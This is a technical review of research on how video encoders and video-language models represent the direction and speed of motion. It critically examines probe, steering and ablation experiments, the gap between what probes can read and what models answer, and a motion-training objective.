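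A model may also not need to represent position before it can represent direction. Motion is an offset from a place at one time to another place at the next, and attention with rotary encoding has direct access to such offsets. It can therefore compare the ball in successive time steps without representing where on the floor the ball is, and could in principle do this in the first few layers.

VideoMAE V2 provides a partial test, because it adds a fixed position vector to each token before the first layer. This addition alone does not link the ball to its location, since the average token would be the same wherever the ball was, but a single layer can make the link. If direction appears at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2 only because position information becomes available late, it should appear much earlier in VideoMAE V2. Joseph and colleagues report that it appears at intermediate depth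 there too. This weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out, because the two models also differ in training and size.

The other published controls leave more room for it:

| Published result | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared of 0.97 for direction | One position as the only cue, which gives 0.34 from the average and 0.60 from the last frame | Positions combined with the time at which they occur |
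| Transfer between halves of the frame | Signals that work only at the trained patches | Information about the ball's position that has spread to other patches |
| No similar rise for counting objects or classifying images | A general improvement of all features at that depth | A rise in position information, which neither task measures |
| A similar rise for detecting shuffled frames | A zone that concerns only the ball clips | Either motion or timed positions, since shuffling disturbs both |

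The missing experiment is a probe for the ball's position at every layer, which would show whether position becomes readable before, with or after direction. It would be simple to run because the clips come with the ball's exact position. A stronger test would remove the position cue by having balls re-enter at the opposite edge.

### A study that finds direction by layer 4

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, an ICML workshop paper from the same year, finds direction in earlier layers. It uses the same Large encoder and a synthetic set of 400 clips, also with eight directions. Its direction probe was correct for 96% of clips at layer 4 and for all of them by layer 7, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

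The layer 7 result does not seriously conflict with the jump that Joseph and colleagues see between layers 7 and 8, because a difference of one layer can come from counting layers from 0 rather than 1, or from reading the features before rather than after a layer. The layer 4 result is harder to reconcile with direction becoming linearly accessible only a third of the way through the model.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. When the task is to pick one of eight directions, any error below 22.5 degrees still counts as correct. A probe that was always off by 20 degrees would score 100% on that task but have an R-squared of 0.88.

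The two scores also treat speed differently. Suppose that an early layer held the ball's velocity (vx, vy) exactly. To choose among eight directions, a linear classifier only has to find the one that the velocity matches best, so it would always be correct. A linear probe for the cosine and sine would do worse, because it has to predict (1, 0) for every ball that moves right, whether vx is 1 or 7, and multiplying vx by a constant cannot do that. Its best possible R-squared is

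(average speed)² / (average of squared speed) = 4² / 20 = 0.80

for speeds from 1 to 7. The same features would thus count as fully decodable by one score and only moderately so by the other. A later layer that separated direction from speed would raise the R-squared to 1 without adding any information about direction.

The choice of clips could affect the results as much as the scoring. If the objects in the workshop paper's clips all started near the centre, their average position would reveal their direction without any comparison between frames. The probe's task may also have been easier if it received the tokens with their places and times, since it could then subtract positions to work out the motion. A high score would also have been easy to reach if the test clips closely resembled the training clips.

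Joseph and colleagues' own measurements show a sign of direction information in early layers. They trained a linear probe for direction, removed from the features everything the probe had used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the score was close to chance. This took 7 probes at layer 2, 57 at layer 3 and 68 at layer 8, so by this measure the large increase comes between layers 2 and 3, long before the zone. The threshold for stopping was low, and a probe that relied on position could have passed it, so the count doesn't show that direction was accurately readable at layer 3. It is consistent with the moderate early scores of the pooled probes.

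The two studies are therefore compatible if the network computes direction in its first few layers and later makes it available across the frame, in a form less mixed with speed. Scoring the ball clips as an eight-way choice at every layer would test this. If accuracy at layer 4 were near 96%, the scoring would explain most of the gap. If it were much lower, the gap would have to come from the workshop's clips or its probe.

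### The ring of preferred directions

So far the evidence comes from probes that combine many features. Joseph and colleagues also looked at individual units in the small networks that follow attention in each layer of the Large V-JEPA 2. To each unit's activity y, at each patch and time step, they fitted the formula

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ,

where θ is the ball's direction and the three β values are constants. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

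y = β₀ + g cos(θ − φ).

The unit is most active when the ball moves in its preferred direction, φ, and least active when it moves the opposite way. The size of the swing is g = √(β₁² + β₂²), and φ is the angle of the point (β₁, β₂). For instance, a unit with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.8 has a swing of 1 and a preferred direction of 53 degrees.

At layer 8 the formula fitted most units well on held-out clips, and the units' preferred directions covered the full circle. Plotted as points, the units formed a ring. At layer 0 the tuning was sporadic and there was no ring. For speed, Joseph and colleagues fitted a parabola, which allowed for units that prefer a medium speed, and found no circular arrangement.

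The ring partly follows from the probe results. If a linear probe can read the cosine and sine of the direction angle, its outputs must trace a circle as the direction goes round, because the cosine and sine themselves trace one. The lack of a ring for speed is also expected, since speed runs from low to high and doesn't return to its starting value.

A unit can also fit the formula well without responding to motion. For example, its activity might rise as the ball gets further to the right. For a ball that starts at x and travels a distance d, the average horizontal position is x + (d/2) cos θ. This has the same form as the fitted formula, with a preferred direction of 0 degrees and the random starting point as noise. Units that responded to the ball's position along different axes would also form a ring.

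Because the balls start at random places, direction explains at most 60% of the variation in a single position, so a unit with a much better fit must be responding to more than a single position. Comparing the distribution of fits with this limit would show how many units exceed it. Fitting the units again on balls that start in a different part of the floor would also help, because a unit tuned to motion should keep its preferred direction and roughly the same average activity, while the average activity of a unit tuned to position should shift.

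When Joseph and colleagues altered activity only within the ring, the decoded direction hardly changed, so the ring alone does not control the whole direction signal.

### The comparison with visual cortex

Neuroscientists also find neurons whose preferred directions together cover the circle, and Joseph and colleagues present their results as a parallel to the primate brain. They compare early layers with the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. They compare late layers with the middle temporal area (MT), which receives input from V1 and specialises in motion. In the conference abstract, they describe the appearance of speed before direction as "mirroring" the hierarchy from V1 to MT, and they call the representations "brain-like".

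The analogy is weakest on the order of speed and direction, because some V1 neurons are already selective for direction. *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores* reviews direct comparisons in primates that found both direction-tuned and speed-tuned neurons in V1. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* discusses an experiment in which the V1 neurons that project to MT were about as selective for direction as MT neurons, which implies that MT inherits this selectivity. Many simpler V1 neurons, by contrast, are poorly tuned to speed, so if either quantity comes first in the cortex, it is more likely to be direction.

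MT appears to add a response to the motion of a whole pattern. A neuron that responds to a small piece of an edge can register only the motion at right angles to that edge, and its signal changes with the fineness of the pattern. *Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity* (Zaharia, Goris and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard model, in which an MT neuron combines direction-selective inputs from V1 that are all consistent with one direction and speed. The ball clips cannot reveal such a step, because they contain one object with one appearance.

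The change from local to widespread signals is a closer match, since MT neurons pool motion over larger regions than V1 neurons do. But an individual MT neuron covers only part of the visual field, whereas a token in the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 can carry the direction of a ball on the other side of the frame. Joseph and colleagues did not compare the encoders' activity with recordings from either area, so the parallel is only an analogy.

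## Changing the internal signal for direction

A probe can accurately read a quantity from a network that doesn't use it. Kim and colleagues found this with speed. They connected a frozen V-JEPA encoder to a language model, trained the combination on captions and ordinary questions, then showed it two copies of a clip and asked whether one was playing faster. A linear probe was 86.7% accurate on the encoder's features and 83.5% accurate on the vectors that entered the language model. The combined model answered correctly only 33.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

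A second model, trained with extra clips that it could answer only from the change in speed, got 92.8% right. Both models had the same frozen encoder, so the score of a probe reading speed from the encoder could not show which model used the speed signal.

Joseph and colleagues tried to test whether the Large V-JEPA 2 model uses its direction signal. Their method was to change the signal, using their ball clips, so they first had to find the part of the features that represents direction.

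### Removing one probe after another

Their method is the repeated probing behind the counts given earlier. It takes the pooled features of all the clips at one layer and repeats four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of the direction.
2. Find the two dimensions of the feature space that the probe's two rows of weights span.
3. Subtract from every feature vector x its component in those dimensions, leaving x − QQᵀx, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span them.
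4. Train a new probe on what is left, and stop when its score is close to chance.

Joseph and colleagues report roughly 40 to 50 usable features for direction at the transition a third of the way through the network, and up to 80 near the output. The count depends heavily on the set-up. Their table of subspace sizes implies only 33 probes at layer 10, compared with 68 at layer 8, yet 25 probes exhausted layer 8 in the steering experiment. The R-squared used as the stopping point is 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another.

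The number of usable probes can exceed the number of dimensions a signal occupies. Direction needs only two numbers, so it doesn't have dozens of independent components even though dozens of probes can predict it. Suppose a network has two features, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the quantity of interest and n is unrelated variation with half the standard deviation of s. The signal affects only x₁, so it occupies one dimension. The best probe computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s and gives an R-squared of 1. Removing that combination leaves x₁ + x₂ = s + 2n, and a new probe can still predict s from this with an R-squared of 0.5.

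The procedure counts two probes here because a good probe's weights cancel noise as well as pick up the signal. The weights therefore don't point exactly along the signal, and removing them leaves some of it behind. A high count does show that many different combinations of features reveal the direction of motion, and that deleting a few of them will not erase this information.

Joseph and colleagues also found that the score for direction repeatedly dropped and recovered as they removed probes, while the score for speed did not. They take this as a sign that the features come in sine and cosine pairs. But each direction probe already removes a sine row and a cosine row together, so pairing would not obviously make the score alternate. Removal also cannot improve the best possible fit to the training clips, because a probe can compute from the full features anything it can compute from the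 reduced ones. The recoveries must therefore come from incomplete training of the probes or from differences between the training and test clips, which makes them weak evidence about how the network arranges direction.

### Steering towards a chosen angle

The removed dimensions give the experimenter something to change. With K probes there are 2K of them, and a matrix V collects them. To steer a feature vector x towards a target angle, Joseph and colleagues calculate the coordinates c* at which all K probes would predict the target, and replace the old coordinates with these:

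x* = Vc* + (x − VVᵀx).

Steering doesn't change the part in brackets, which is everything outside the 2K dimensions. With 20 probes there are 40 equations and 40 unknown coordinates, so c* is normally the same for every clip. Steering to "up" thus overwrites 40 dimensions with one fixed set of values, however the ball was moving, and leaves the other 984 unchanged.

In the main text, Joseph and colleagues report that steering with all the probes at layer 8 reduces the error to under 0.5 degrees, compared with over 80 degrees for a single probe. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the method chooses the coordinates so that the steering probes predict the target. If the same probes are also used to measure the result, the algebra guarantees an error near zero. The large error for a single probe would also be expected if the measurement combined all the probes, because most of them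 would still give the old direction.

The paper's appendix reports a test that is harder to pass. The steering dimensions came from 240 clips, and a separate probe was trained on 103 others. Those 103 clips were then steered towards 90 degrees, and the separate probe read their direction. Before steering, its readings missed the target by 82.9 degrees on average, which is close to chance. Steering with one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees. Steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees, not far above the separate probe's error of 4.9 degrees when reading the true direction of unsteered clips.

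The steering therefore changes something that independently trained probes share. The error relative to the true direction also rose as the error relative to the target fell. Joseph and colleagues argue that this confirms a real shift in the representation, but it adds little evidence, because a probe gives one angle per clip, and an angle near the target has to be far from any true direction that differs from the target.

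In their conference abstract, Joseph and colleagues contrast the dozens of dimensions needed here with the few that suffice to steer language models. Much of that difference may come from steering along probe weights. In the example with two features, raising s by 1 means adding 1 to x₁. Steering along the weights of the probe x₁ − x₂ instead adds 0.5 to x₁ and subtracts 0.5 from x₂. This raises that probe's output by the same amount but has no effect on a probe that reads x₁ + x₂.

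A simpler intervention is to subtract the average features of clips that move right from the average features of clips that move up, and add the difference to a rightward clip. Adding this vector must shift the output of every linear probe that is correct on average for both directions by the right amount, because a linear probe's output for averaged features equals the average of its outputs for the individual clips. If one such vector moved the held-out probe's output to the target, the need for 40 dimensions would come from the steering method rather than the representation.

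### Deleting direction and comparing with random deletions

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a workshop study, instead deletes the direction signal. It combines probes that favour few features with differences between class averages, and finds direction spread over 57% of the feature dimensions. It reports that deleting the direction subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of deleting random directions in feature space. The ratio was 54 in the larger "Huge" encoder and 5.3 on real clips from Kinetics, a collection of human action videos.

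A comparison with random deletions is essential, because any large enough change to a network will disturb its output. But most random directions in a large feature space carry little of the variation between inputs, so deleting them does almost nothing and can make the ratio very large. Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which eight dimensions related to speed held 16.6% of the features' total energy (their summed squares), while 24 random dimensions held only 2.4%. The researchers therefore added a control with 24 random dimensions chosen to hold 16.2%. Without such a control, a factor of 43 could partly reflect the size of the deletion.

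The workshop study also measures how well a direction subspace carries over between settings. It reports scores of 0.35 for geometric alignment and 0.99 for retained causal effect, so deleting subspaces that line up only moderately can have almost the same effect. This fits the redundancy that Joseph and colleagues found, so the dimensions identified in any one study should not be taken as the network's only direction signal.

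### Cutting off nearby attention

Changing the features directly reveals little about how the network produces them, so Joseph and colleagues also interfered with attention. At the transition, they had found some attention heads (parallel units within a layer) that draw mostly on tokens nearby in space and time. In those layers only, they set the attention between nearby tokens to zero and scaled up the rest to compensate. They then measured the effect on direction, physical plausibility and classification of ImageNet photographs.

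| Attention removed | Direction R² | Plausibility accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

The combined condition almost eliminates the direction signal, though either half of the condition alone weakens it very little. The amount of attention removed does not explain this, because the combined condition removes at most about half of the tokens that a given token could attend to, while removing everything within three time steps takes away about two thirds and leaves direction at 0.83. ImageNet accuracy barely changes, so the features are still useful for classifying images.

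This is good evidence that the network depends on nearby attention to keep direction in a linearly readable form. The direction information may be gone or may only have changed form, and training a new probe on the altered network would show which. Either way, the experiment is about how the direction signal arises and doesn't show whether later layers use it.

### Direction and physical plausibility

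A model might use direction to judge whether an event is possible, because some of the impossible clips in IntPhys, the benchmark used for the plausibility scores, show an object suddenly reversing direction. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the dimensions that the direction probes span with those that the plausibility probes span.

The overlap score is the share of the plausibility weights' squared length that lies inside the direction subspace. It was between 7 and 13% from layer 8 to layer 19. The average angle between the subspaces was 69 to 75 degrees, where 90 would be fully perpendicular.

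Random subspaces give the same result. On average, a random vector in d dimensions has a fraction k/d of its squared length inside any given k-dimensional subspace. The direction subspace at layer 8 has 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3%, and the measured overlap is 12.9%. In the last four layers, the direction subspace grows to 400 dimensions and the overlap rises to about 39%, which also matches chance. The speed subspace is smaller and overlaps correspondingly less, under 3% at most layers.

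Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two tasks do not share a variable. The overlap score is too crude to rule out a shared variable, because it compares weights and ignores how much the features vary. If one feature varies ten times as much as the others, a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on another feature, but adds only a hundredth as much to the overlap.

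The attention experiment gives better evidence for separate signals. Removing attention within three time steps left direction at 0.83 but reduced plausibility to chance, while the combined condition nearly eliminated direction and left plausibility at 61.7%. So a readable direction signal is not enough for the plausibility probe to succeed, and the probe can score above chance when little of that signal remains. However, the two measurements come from different clips. A more direct test would be to steer the direction of an object in the IntPhys clips and check whether the plausibility reading changes.

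In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (May 2026), Nahid Alam trained a probe at layer 5 of the 12-layer VideoMAE-base to tell possible clips from impossible ones, and took the probe's normalised weights as a vector v. Adding 5v to every token made the probe classify all 72 test clips as impossible, and subtracting 5v made it classify them all as possible.

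The change in the probe's prediction was guaranteed, because the same layer-5 probe was used both to obtain the vector and to measure its effect. The probe's score is w·f + b, where f is the average token. The vector v is w divided by its length, so adding αv to every token raises the score by α times the length of w. A large enough α will flip the probe's prediction for any clip, even if the probe was trained on random labels.

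Alam also added the vector at each layer in turn, which changed the judgement at layers 0 to 5 but never at layers 6 to 11. Alam attributes this to where the network represents physics, but the probe reads layer 5, so changes at later layers could not have affected it. The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative because the change had to pass through other layers before reaching the probe, but they lack a comparison with a random vector of the same size.

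Alam also reports an angle of 90.0 degrees between the plausibility vector and a vector for left-right motion. Unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so this result is also expected by chance.

### Reading an answer or a prediction

Most of these experiments measure success with another probe. Joseph and colleagues steer layer 8 and read the result with a held-out probe at the same layer, so their test does not involve the 15 layers after it. It therefore cannot show whether the network would predict a different future for the ball.

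The layer with the best probe score may not be the best one to change. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* finds that in video generators, probe scores for physical plausibility peak in the middle layers, while disturbing early layers, and in one model late layers too, affects the generated video most.

Kim and colleagues instead measured how their trained video-language model's answers changed when they removed the eight speed dimensions from every visual token entering it. Accuracy on new combinations of clips and speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, but only to 97.2% in the random control of equal energy. This is direct evidence that the model uses those dimensions to answer questions about speed.

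The equivalent test for direction gave a different result. Eight dimensions respond when a clip is mirrored, but removing them lowered accuracy on new direction questions only from 98.5% to 97.6%. The model evidently doesn't need those dimensions to report direction. It may get direction from other features, or compute it from the object's positions at successive times, which the remaining features can still encode.

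Video generators offer the clearest evidence that changing an internal signal can change motion, because the motion is visible in the video. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) steered three generators that turn noise into video step by step. They trained a probe on simulated clips of a rolling ball and used its weights for "right" as the steering signal, with a separate vector for each token. They applied this signal at one layer during the first 10 of 40 steps, to 52 random starting points from which each generator normally made the ball roll left. An object tracker classified the motion in the resulting videos.

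Steering the signal to the right made the ball roll right in 45% of the videos from Wan 2.1, 35% from CogVideoX-1.5 and 31% from Open-Sora 2.0. Steering it to the left never did. Asking for rightward motion in the text prompt worked less well, at 30%, 1.7% and 4% respectively. Steering also damaged many videos. When it pointed left, the way the ball was already going, the tracker classified only 77%, 50% and 33% of the videos as leftward.

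This shows that the steered signal affects the video, but that signal may not be direction itself. Kneifl and colleagues used a different vector for each place and time, so the vectors together could have encoded "ball on the right, late in the clip". That would produce rightward motion without any signal for direction that is independent of position. When they used one pooled vector for all tokens, weak steering had no clear effect, and strong steering smeared or destroyed the video before the ball turned.

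A similar test is possible for V-JEPA 2 using its predictor, the network that estimates the features of hidden patches during training. In a comparable test, *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) changes one internal coordinate in a smaller model of a simulated robot arm and follows the effect through the model's learned predictions.

The experimenter would show the model the first half of a clip in which the ball rolls right, change the direction signal at layer 8 to "up", and run the remaining layers and the predictor. The experimenter could then compare the predicted features for the second half with the encoder's features for two real continuations, one where the ball keeps rolling right and one where it turns upward from the same point. A random change of equal size would serve as the control. If the prediction moved towards the upward continuation, and the random change had no such effect,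 the model would be using the direction signal to predict where the ball goes. If the prediction still matched the ball rolling right, the change would have affected the probe's reading but not the prediction.

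## Coloured shapes shown to video-language models

Researchers can ask a video-language model which way something moved and compare its answer with what a probe reads inside the model. Lee and colleagues did this in May 2026 with clips of a single moving object. In LLaVA-Video-7B, probes read the direction of motion almost perfectly at every stage, but the model's answers were barely better than chance.

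### Four kinds of clip

MoDirect is a family of datasets containing training clips, a synthetic benchmark and a benchmark of real footage. In the synthetic benchmark, the object is either a drawn shape, such as a yellow circle, or an everyday object cut out of a photograph. The background is either computer-generated or a photograph of a natural scene. Each of the four combinations has 6,000 clips, in which the object moves left, right, up or down in a straight line at constant speed.

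Crossing the type of object with the type of background shows which of them makes the task harder. If a model does worse on cut-outs than on drawn shapes over the same kind of background, the cause must be the object. Cut-outs can also mislead, because the program can move a photographed car backwards. The natural backgrounds are static photographs, so they add clutter but only the object moves.

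The question always asks for the direction from the viewer's perspective, which avoids confusion with the left and right of a person in the picture. The four answers appear in random order, so a model that always picks A scores 25%, as does one that links each direction to a fixed letter.

The random starting points weaken the position cue but do not remove it. If a small object always travels half the width or height of a square frame from an evenly distributed starting point, it ends in the right half after moving right and in the upper half after moving up. An object in the top right quarter could have done either, so the best guess from the last frame alone is right 50% of the time. This rises to 75% if the object always travels three quarters of the frame. A score close to 100% therefore requires information about the object's position in at least two frames, unless the objects cross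 almost the whole frame.

### From the encoder to the answer

LLaVA-Video-7B received eight frames of each clip. A linear probe on the encoder's output identified the direction in 99.8% of the simplest clips, which show drawn shapes on generated backgrounds. A probe after the projector was 96.5% accurate, and probes on the visual tokens within the language model averaged 98.1% across layers. Lee and colleagues also probed the answer position, the last token before the answer, whose vector the model uses to choose its next word. Probes there were 95.3% accurate, but only 27.6% of the model's answers were correct.

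Lee and colleagues call this difference the direction binding gap, because the model encodes direction but does not connect it to the right answer. The lettered options did not cause the gap. The model scored 27.8% when the options were the words "left", "right", "up" and "down", and 19.7% when it answered in its own words, while probe accuracy stayed above 90% in both cases. They also tried writing direction words along the edges of the frame and asking the model to describe the object's first and last positions, but the best combination raised the score to only 34.7%.

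One likely cause is that few training questions depend on the direction of motion. In LLaVA-Video-178K, a large set of training questions about video, an automatic classifier judged that only 0.91% did. The true share is probably even lower. When people checked the classifier on another dataset, only 19.1% of the questions it had picked out depended on direction, and it had missed 12.5% of the questions that did. With the same error rates, the true share in LLaVA-Video-178K would be about 0.2%.

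By contrast, Lee and colleagues fitted the probes to 70% of the labelled clips. The gap is therefore between a readout trained for this task and a model that had to answer without examples. It shows that the model contains information it could learn to use, but not that some part of the model is broken.

### Motion or a record of positions

Lee and colleagues write that the encoder preserves a near-perfect direction signal. But the encoder, SigLIP, processes each frame separately, so the 99.8% score shows only that it records where the object is in each frame. The probe then gets the direction by subtracting positions between frames. The same applies to the projector, which also converts each frame's features separately.

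The language model is the first place where information from different frames can be combined. At the answer position, the probe receives a single vector, so the language model must already have gathered information from several frames there. This is stronger evidence than the encoder score, but it doesn't prove that the model computed a direction. The vector could hold the object's starting and final positions separately, again leaving the probe to subtract them. Clips in which the object leaves at one edge and re-enters at the opposite one would help distinguish these possibilities.

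The record of positions also depends on what the clip looks like. Lee and colleagues trained a probe at the projector on drawn shapes over generated backgrounds and tested it on the other three kinds of clip. Its accuracy averaged 42.8% across these and was close to chance, at 28.5%, on cut-outs over natural scenes. The weights it had learned for locating simple shapes did not carry over to photographs, and a language model that learns to read direction from simple shapes could have the same problem.

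### The gap in nine models

The gap also appears in other video-language models. All the figures below are for the simplest clips, with the probe at the answer position.

| Model | Probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 90.5% | 25.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 93.6% | 31.2% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 91.1% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 75.3% | 25.8% |
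| Video-LLaVA-7B | 77.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 97.8% | 66.6% |

The two Qwen models are the exceptions. In their abstract, Lee and colleagues attribute most above-chance scores to prediction biases, but a bias alone cannot raise a score above 25% on balanced clips. A bias combined with partial information can, because a model that detects only the axis of motion can score 50%. This could account for Qwen2.5-VL's score of 45.1%, but not Qwen3-VL's 66.6%.

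The choice of nine models also makes the failure look more uniform than it is. On the same clips, the 7B version of VideoLLaMA3 scored 56.4%, while the 2B version in the table scored 31.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 69.5%, but LLaVA-Video-72B only 36.5%. Among closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.1% and GPT-4o 46.6%. All nine models in the table have a gap of at least 31 points between probe and answer accuracy, but some other video-language models of that period answered well above chance.

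Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, found a parallel gap for whether an object speeds up or slows down.

### Training on simple shapes

If the model only lacks training examples, more training should close the gap. Lee and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on MoDirect-Inst, a set of 100,000 clip-question pairs. The clips show drawn shapes on generated backgrounds, either standing still or moving in eight directions along straight, zigzag, circular and back-and-forth paths. Some questions are about colour or location instead of motion, to preserve the model's other abilities. The researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained only the projector and LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the language model.

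Accuracy on new clips of the same kind rose from 27.6% to 99.7%. To see where the answer formed, Lee and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step for choosing a word to the vectors of earlier layers. Before training, the logit lens's accuracy was near chance at every layer. After training, it rose in the late layers until it matched the probe's.

This result is better evidence that the model can work out direction than any of the probe scores are. The frozen encoder still supplies only positions, and without a probe to compare them, the projector and language model must work out the answer from those positions.

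The skill transferred only partly to other clips. Accuracy fell to 81.1% for cut-outs on generated backgrounds, 75.3% for drawn shapes on natural scenes, and 61.0% for cut-outs on natural scenes. Replacing the drawn shape with a cut-out lowered accuracy by 14 to 19 percentage points, depending on the background, and replacing the generated background with a natural scene lowered it by 20 to 24 points, depending on the object.

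Lee and colleagues describe this as the binding gap reopening. On cut-outs over natural scenes, the probe was 12.1 points more accurate than the model's answers, so it must have been only about 73% accurate, compared with about 100% on the simplest clips. The model's own accuracy fell by 39 points between the two kinds of clip. About 27 of those points therefore correspond to direction becoming harder to decode, and only 12 to the model failing to use the direction information that could be decoded.

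### The length of the direction vectors

To find out what had changed inside the model, Lee and colleagues computed a vector for each direction of motion and each kind of clip. They averaged the vectors at the answer position over all clips with that direction and subtracted the average over all clips of that kind:

v(right) = average over rightward clips − average over all clips.

This is called a difference in means. For example, with two features, if the rightward clips average (5, 5) and all clips average (2, 1), then v(right) = (3, 4), which has length 5. If another kind of clip gives (1.5, 2), that vector points the same way in feature space but is half as long.

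The trained model showed much the same pattern. In the late layers, the vectors for a given direction had nearly the same orientation for all four kinds of clip, with cosine similarities above 0.9. The vectors became shorter as the clips became more complex. At layer 21, their length was 28.9 for the simplest clips and 14.2 for cut-outs on natural scenes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a shared representation of direction, but that the signal is too weak on complex clips.

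To test this, they took the vector for each clip's true direction and rescaled the clip's activity along it to the average length found on the simplest clips. They left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose on the complex clips, by up to 15.5 points for cut-outs on natural scenes.

This shows that later processing uses these vectors, which the probes could not show. It is weaker evidence that the signal is faint, because the experimenters have to know the correct direction to choose which vector to rescale, so the intervention may supply part of the answer. Even with this help, accuracy on the hardest clips rises by 15.5 points to only about 76%.

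A short average vector can arise in two ways. Every clip may have a signal at half strength, or three quarters of the clips may have a full signal in the right direction while the rest have a full signal in the opposite direction. The average vector is half the full length in both cases, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Amplifying the signal would help in the first case, but in the second it would make the wrong answers more confident. The probe's accuracy of about 73% suggests that many clips have a wrong or missing signal. A fairer test would double each clip's activity along all the direction vectors without using the correct answer.

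### Adding a motion objective

The diagnosis led Lee and colleagues to a training method, DeltaDirect, that strengthens the signal where it enters the language model. For each pair of successive frames, the method averages the change in the projector's features F over all N patches:

δₜ = (1/N) Σₙ (Fₜ₊₁[n] − Fₜ[n]).

A linear layer then predicts the direction of motion from this average change, as Wδₜ + b. The target mₜ is the object's displacement divided by its length. With eight frames there are seven pairs, and the motion loss is the mean squared distance between prediction and target:

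L_motion = (1/7) Σₜ ‖(Wδₜ + b) − mₜ‖².

The total loss is L_answer + λL_motion, where L_answer is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Lee and colleagues set λ to 1.

If an object moves 3 pixels right and 4 up between two frames, the target is (0.6, 0.8). If the linear layer predicts (0.5, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Had the object moved the opposite way, the target would have been (−0.6, −0.8), and the squared distance for the same prediction would have been 1.1² + 1.4² = 3.17. If the squared distance is 0.05 for each of the seven pairs and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the total loss is −ln 0.5 + 0.05, or about 0.74. After training, the linear layer is discarded, and the model takes the same input as before.

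The encoder and projector process each frame separately, so this objective cannot teach them to detect motion. It can only make the object's position easier to read from each frame's average features, across different objects and backgrounds.

The linear layer cannot do even this perfectly if speeds vary. Differences between frames add up, so two steps of 5 pixels must produce the same total change in features as one step of 10 pixels. But the targets for the two short steps add up to a length of 2, while the target for the long step has a length of 1. The constant b cannot fix this, because each direction would need a different value. The objective can still push the predictions towards the correct side.

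It had the intended effect on the projector. A probe trained on the simplest clips now averaged 68.6% on the other three kinds, compared with 42.2% after ordinary training. The model's answers improved too, although the direction vectors did not return to full length:

| Clips | Answers before training | After ordinary training | With DeltaDirect | Vector length, ordinary | Vector length, DeltaDirect |
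|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shape, generated background | 27.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Cut-out, generated background | 23.4% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| Drawn shape, natural background | 26.9% | 75.3% | 86.1% | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Cut-out, natural background | 25.8% | 61.0% | 72.5% | 14.2 | 17.0 |
| Average | 25.9% | 79.3% | 85.9% | | |

The objective's effect depends heavily on where it is applied. When Lee and colleagues applied it at the answer position, where they had found the gap, average accuracy on the synthetic clips was only 27.7%. They suggest that applying it there disturbs the vector the model needs to produce the answer letter.

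The benefit of DeltaDirect also depends on the model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained only 0.8 points over ordinary training, averaged across the synthetic and real tests. For mPLUG-Owl3-7B, the average fell from 86.6% to 85.2%, despite the accompanying text's claim that DeltaDirect improved every model. Ordinary training on simple shapes had already raised mPLUG-Owl3's score on cut-outs over natural scenes from 25.4% to 89.5%. The poor transfer that motivated DeltaDirect is therefore partly specific to LLaVA-Video.

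### Transfer to real clips

Lee and colleagues also tested the models on 2,024 real clips, without training them on any real footage for this task. Of the clips, 722 come from Something-Something v2 and show people pushing or pulling objects. Another 899 come from the KTH dataset and show people walking, jogging or running. The remaining 403 come from TOMATO, a benchmark of questions about events that unfold over time.

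| Real clips | Chance | Before training | After ordinary training | With DeltaDirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 50.0% | 52.2% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| KTH | 50.0% | 50.3% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| TOMATO | 19.0% | 26.8% | 35.8% | 38.1% |
| Average | 39.7% | 43.1% | 58.6% | 64.5% |

Ordinary training on synthetic clips produced most of the 21.4-point improvement, and DeltaDirect added 5.9 points. Lee and colleagues give the improvement as 21.9 points and the synthetic score as 85.4% in an abstract listed by ICML. The transfer is impressive for training on drawn shapes, but some of the real clips offer easier cues than motion. People usually face the way they walk, and the starting position is a strong cue in the Something-Something v2 clips. A single-frame baseline would show how much of the improvement could come from such cues.

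Training on direction also led the DeltaDirect model to describe motion that one clip does not clearly show. When Lee and colleagues asked about a hand placing cheese on a sandwich, the model's answer added that the hand was moving clockwise. Scores on general video benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly.

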